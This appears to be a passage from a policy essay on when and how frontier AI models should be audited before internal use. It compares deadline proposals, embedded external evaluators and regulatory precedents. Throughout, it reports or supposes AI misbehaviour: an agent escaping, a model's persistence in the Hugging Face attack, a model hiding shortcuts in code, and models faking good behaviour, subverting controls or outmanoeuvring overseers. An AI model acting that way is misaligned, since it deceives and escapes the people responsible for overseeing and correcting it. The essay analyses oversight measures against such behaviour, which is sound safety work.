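OpenAI has also proposed tying the deadline to what a model can do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew. At each threshold, every participating developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before proceeding. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor the model.

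One proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI has published how its models' scores changed over time, and would use perplexity alongside other tests.

A capability threshold applies whether a company calls its activity testing, internal use or release, and it covers models that never go on sale. OpenAI already has its own thresholds. When it strengthened its safeguards in August, it cited the Hugging Face incident and the chance that Astra would reach one of those thresholds.

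Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, though, because two models can predict text equally well and behave very differently after reinforcement learning. For example, the persistence of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack wouldn't necessarily show up in its perplexity score. Companies would also have to use the same texts and split them into tokens the same way, or their scores wouldn't be comparable.

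OpenAI has not said where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check. It is also unclear whether "proceeding" covers using a model that has reached a threshold or only building a stronger one. Under the second reading, staff could keep using an unaudited model while the company prepared its evidence.

### A 21-day audit under each proposal

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0, wants staff to start using it for agentic work that day, and plans to release it on day 42. An audit takes 21 days, with tests for scheming in the first seven. It starts on day 0, except under the first proposal, where the company pauses training for the audit when 30 days of training remain.

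| Deadline | Delay to internal use | Use before the audit is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Release | None | 21 days |
| Before training continues | 21 days | None, if the findings still hold after 30 more days of training |
| Same assurance as for release | 21 days | None |
| Scheming tests before use | 7 days | 14 days |
| One-day check, then full audit | 1 day for the pilot group, 21 for everyone else | 20 days, by the pilot group only |
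| Risk report | None | 21 days |
| Capability threshold, model below it | None | 21 days |
| Capability threshold, model at it | 21 days if internal use has to stop | None if internal use has to stop, otherwise 21 days |

The release row assumes that the auditors start promptly. If they started on day 21 and finished just in time for release, staff would have used the model for all 42 days before the results arrived.

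For any one group of users, the delay and the unaudited use always add up to 21 days. Moving the deadline only changes how the company splits those days between the two. To reduce the total, auditors have to start earlier. If they could do 14 days of the work on an earlier checkpoint, the strict rules would delay internal use by 7 days, and the risk report would leave 7 days of unaudited use.

A day of unaudited use is riskier when more people use the model. A pilot group of ten people would have 200 person-days with the model before the audit ended, whereas a staff of 1,000 would have 21,000. If the audit then found that the model hid shortcuts in its code, the company would have to recheck the work of ten people after the pilot, or of all 1,000 after company-wide use. If the company required the same assurance for internal use as for release, it would have no work to recheck, but it would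 have to wait three weeks to use the model.

### Who would carry out the audit

A company's own interpretability team can start sooner than outside auditors, but it is less independent because it works for executives who have a release date in mind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting outsiders inside the company, with access like that of employees who do similar work.

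METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This gives some idea of how much a 21-day audit can cover, since one person took that long to examine part of one company's monitoring. The second assessment was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the team could not query the model involved.

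Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised such evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

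| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring in a second assessment | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
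| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; public results on released models only |

Apollo Research's work is the closest to an audit for internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, including whether subversion occurs during internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claim Apollo will test in that area, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can test this only after staff have used the models, so its work can inform a decision to continue internal use but not the decision to begin.

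Goodfire will do most of the interpretability work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an auditor is in an awkward position when its client has tried to buy it. Someone else should probably give the public verdict on whether a model is fit for internal use.

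Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit research lab will get access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its full report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce found that an internal model was unfit for use, it could therefore tell the committee but not the public.

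These terms are still better than the earlier ones. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and a sample contract treated unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to attest.

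Critics have focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but hopes it is a step towards the original promise, not a retreat from it.

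Publication may also be slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit. It is harder to justify when the finding is that staff are using a badly aligned model, unless publishing it would help the model evade its monitors.

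Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for responding, and serious concerns would go to the board or, if that failed, eventually to a government body. They acknowledge drawbacks, including the staff time required and the risk that assessors take trade secrets to a rival. Vetting and cooling-off periods can reduce that risk.

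Continuous assessment would suit an internal-use gate much better than occasional visits. Auditors already on site would know the tools and the earlier checkpoints, so they could do more of the 21 days' work before the final checkpoint arrived. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. This would fit well with the risk report that Maheshwari and colleagues recommend, because the company would have to state its claims in writing and the evaluators could then test them.

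### Precedents from pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Stix and colleagues looked for American industries in which the government oversees a dangerous product before it goes on sale. They focused on three where an accident could spread quickly and be hard to undo.

The strictest rules concern pathogens such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory needs a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess or use one, whatever the purpose. It has to submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

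Rules on new chemicals depend on the scale of use. A manufacturer that makes small quantities solely for research has to assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the chemical. Before trying the chemical on a test market, it has to persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the test poses no unreasonable risk. The application states the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people who may receive or be exposed to the chemical.

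A pesticide maker needs an experimental use permit from the EPA before it tests an unregistered product. It has to supply results from appropriate earlier tests, such as those for toxicity to plants and animals, and the EPA can refuse the permit if the data are inadequate.

These examples show that a government can require evidence before a product goes on sale and still let companies do research. The cap on exposure to a new chemical is a good model for a pilot with a limited group of users. Such a cap would give a regulator a definite limit to enforce, which the term "extensive" internal use does not.

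The pathogen and pesticide rules are weaker precedents for an interpretability audit. A laboratory that registers to keep the Ebola virus already knows that the virus is dangerous and has to show that it can handle the virus safely, whereas auditors of an AI model are trying to find out whether the model is dangerous. The pathogen rules therefore support security and containment before first use more than they support a long study of the model. The pesticide rules are closer, but they rely on toxicity tests that regulators know how to interpret, and interpretability has no comparable tests yet.

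The chemical rules also treat small-scale research as the safer stage. With AI, research is one of the riskiest uses, because the model can influence its successor. Copying the chemical rules directly would regulate most lightly the work that most needs checking.

### Evidence that comes only from use

Opponents of an early deadline can point out that both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered their models' worst behaviour only after giving staff access. An audit before first use would lack evidence from staff use, so a company might delay a model for three weeks and still miss the important problems.

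This is a good objection to requiring complete assurance before anyone uses the model. It is a weaker objection to a short check followed by a pilot, because the pilot provides some of the missing evidence while the company can still limit the damage. The auditors would still have to state which risks, such as the rarest failures, they left to monitoring.

An early deadline would also slow safety research, though less if the pilot started with safety researchers using the model for work that people can check. Halting a training run would slow their research more, since they would also have to wait for later checkpoints to study.

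### Rivals that don't wait

A company that waits 21 days before using each model might fall behind one that doesn't. In the earlier example of a model that made a team 1.5 times as productive, the team would lose a week of work by waiting. If new models came 57 days apart, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did, that would be a loss of about 12%. This probably overstates the loss, since overall progress speeds up by less than individual productivity does.

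A loss of that size could matter in a close race. Shared thresholds are meant to solve this problem by holding rivals to the same rule, which a law could also do. Either would need a way to verify that competitors comply, which makes outside auditors more important.

Skipping the checks can also cause delays. After the agent escaped in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for up to 11 days, about half as long as the audit in the example. An interpretability audit might not have prevented that escape, which involved a faulty network setting, so the incident is an argument for early safeguards in general.

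### Use under the name of testing

A company could avoid a requirement to audit a model before internal use by calling the first six weeks of use a test. The label would often be partly true, because testing and ordinary work overlap.

One reply is that a company is using the model if it keeps the code, training data or grades the model produces, whatever it calls the activity. The gate could also apply when the model gets permissions such as write access to the company's code or the right to start jobs on a training cluster. Auditors can find both in the company's records.

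In an earlier paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report what proportion of their internal inference runs on internally deployed models. A similar figure for each unreleased model would make it harder to relabel internal use as testing. If a model supposedly under test accounted for a third of the company's internal inference, people would probably question whether it was only being tested.

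OpenAI's proposal for training runs mostly avoids this problem because it applies before the model is ready for use or testing. Capability thresholds avoid it too. Under the other proposals, large evaluations would still need separate safeguards, since the Hugging Face attack came from genuine tests.

### Verdicts that interpretability cannot support

The most serious objection to an interpretability deadline in particular is that the tools aren't good enough. Going by the exercises with planted flaws, an audit could take 21 days, find nothing and leave the company only slightly better informed. A required audit that nearly always found no problems could also become a formality and give staff too much confidence in the model.

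Supporters can reply that requiring an audit before internal use doesn't mean setting a pass mark. The rule could require the company to finish the audit, consider its results together with the behavioural tests and explain its decision. An audit that found a problem would be useful even if finding none proved little.

That reply justifies including interpretability among the evidence, but not a three-week delay for it alone. A short white-box check seems easier to defend, and Anthropic's 24-hour test already included one. The slower work could continue during the pilot, and auditors could record how often it found something the short check missed. After several models, the company would have much better evidence about whether the longer audit was worth waiting for.

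### Delays that widen the gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that checking a model when it is ready for release may be too late. A model used inside the company helps to build a more capable successor, and the first model's goals help determine the successor's. By the time the successor is ready for release, it might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape, and competition would add pressure to release it.

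Delaying release leaves the public, outside researchers and most of government further behind what companies have. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. It acknowledges that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that public release helps rivals with their own AI research, which it describes as plausibly the biggest downside.

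The argument applies most directly to audits due at release. In the 21-day example, the gap between internal use and release starts at 42 days. If auditors asked for another 21 days just before release, the gap would grow to 63 days while staff kept using the model. An audit before internal use would shorten the gap to 21 days if the release date stayed the same, or leave it at 42 if release were also delayed by 21 days.

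The argument therefore doesn't count against pausing training, or against requiring release-level assurance or scheming tests before internal use, because all three slow internal use as well. Nor does it count against a risk report, which delays nothing. It partly applies to the staged approach, because the pilot group would have the model 41 days before the public, even though most staff would wait until day 21. If that group consisted of AI researchers, the people building the next model would have the longest head start.

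The gap would not grow if a shared threshold required developers to stop both building and using models beyond the limit. But if a developer could keep using a model internally while it prepared the evidence for release, the threshold would cause the delay that the post warns about.

A footnote to the post goes further, recommending that models nearly or fully capable of automating AI research be released publicly *before* the company uses them for that research. It acknowledges that internal use might help a company assess a model's alignment, but prefers that models start in lower-stakes settings. An audit due at release would then also come before the most sensitive internal work. This rule is difficult to apply to a model that a company decides not to sell, like Mythos Preview. Under it, Anthropic would have had to keep Mythos Preview out of its own AI research for as long as it kept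 the model from the public.
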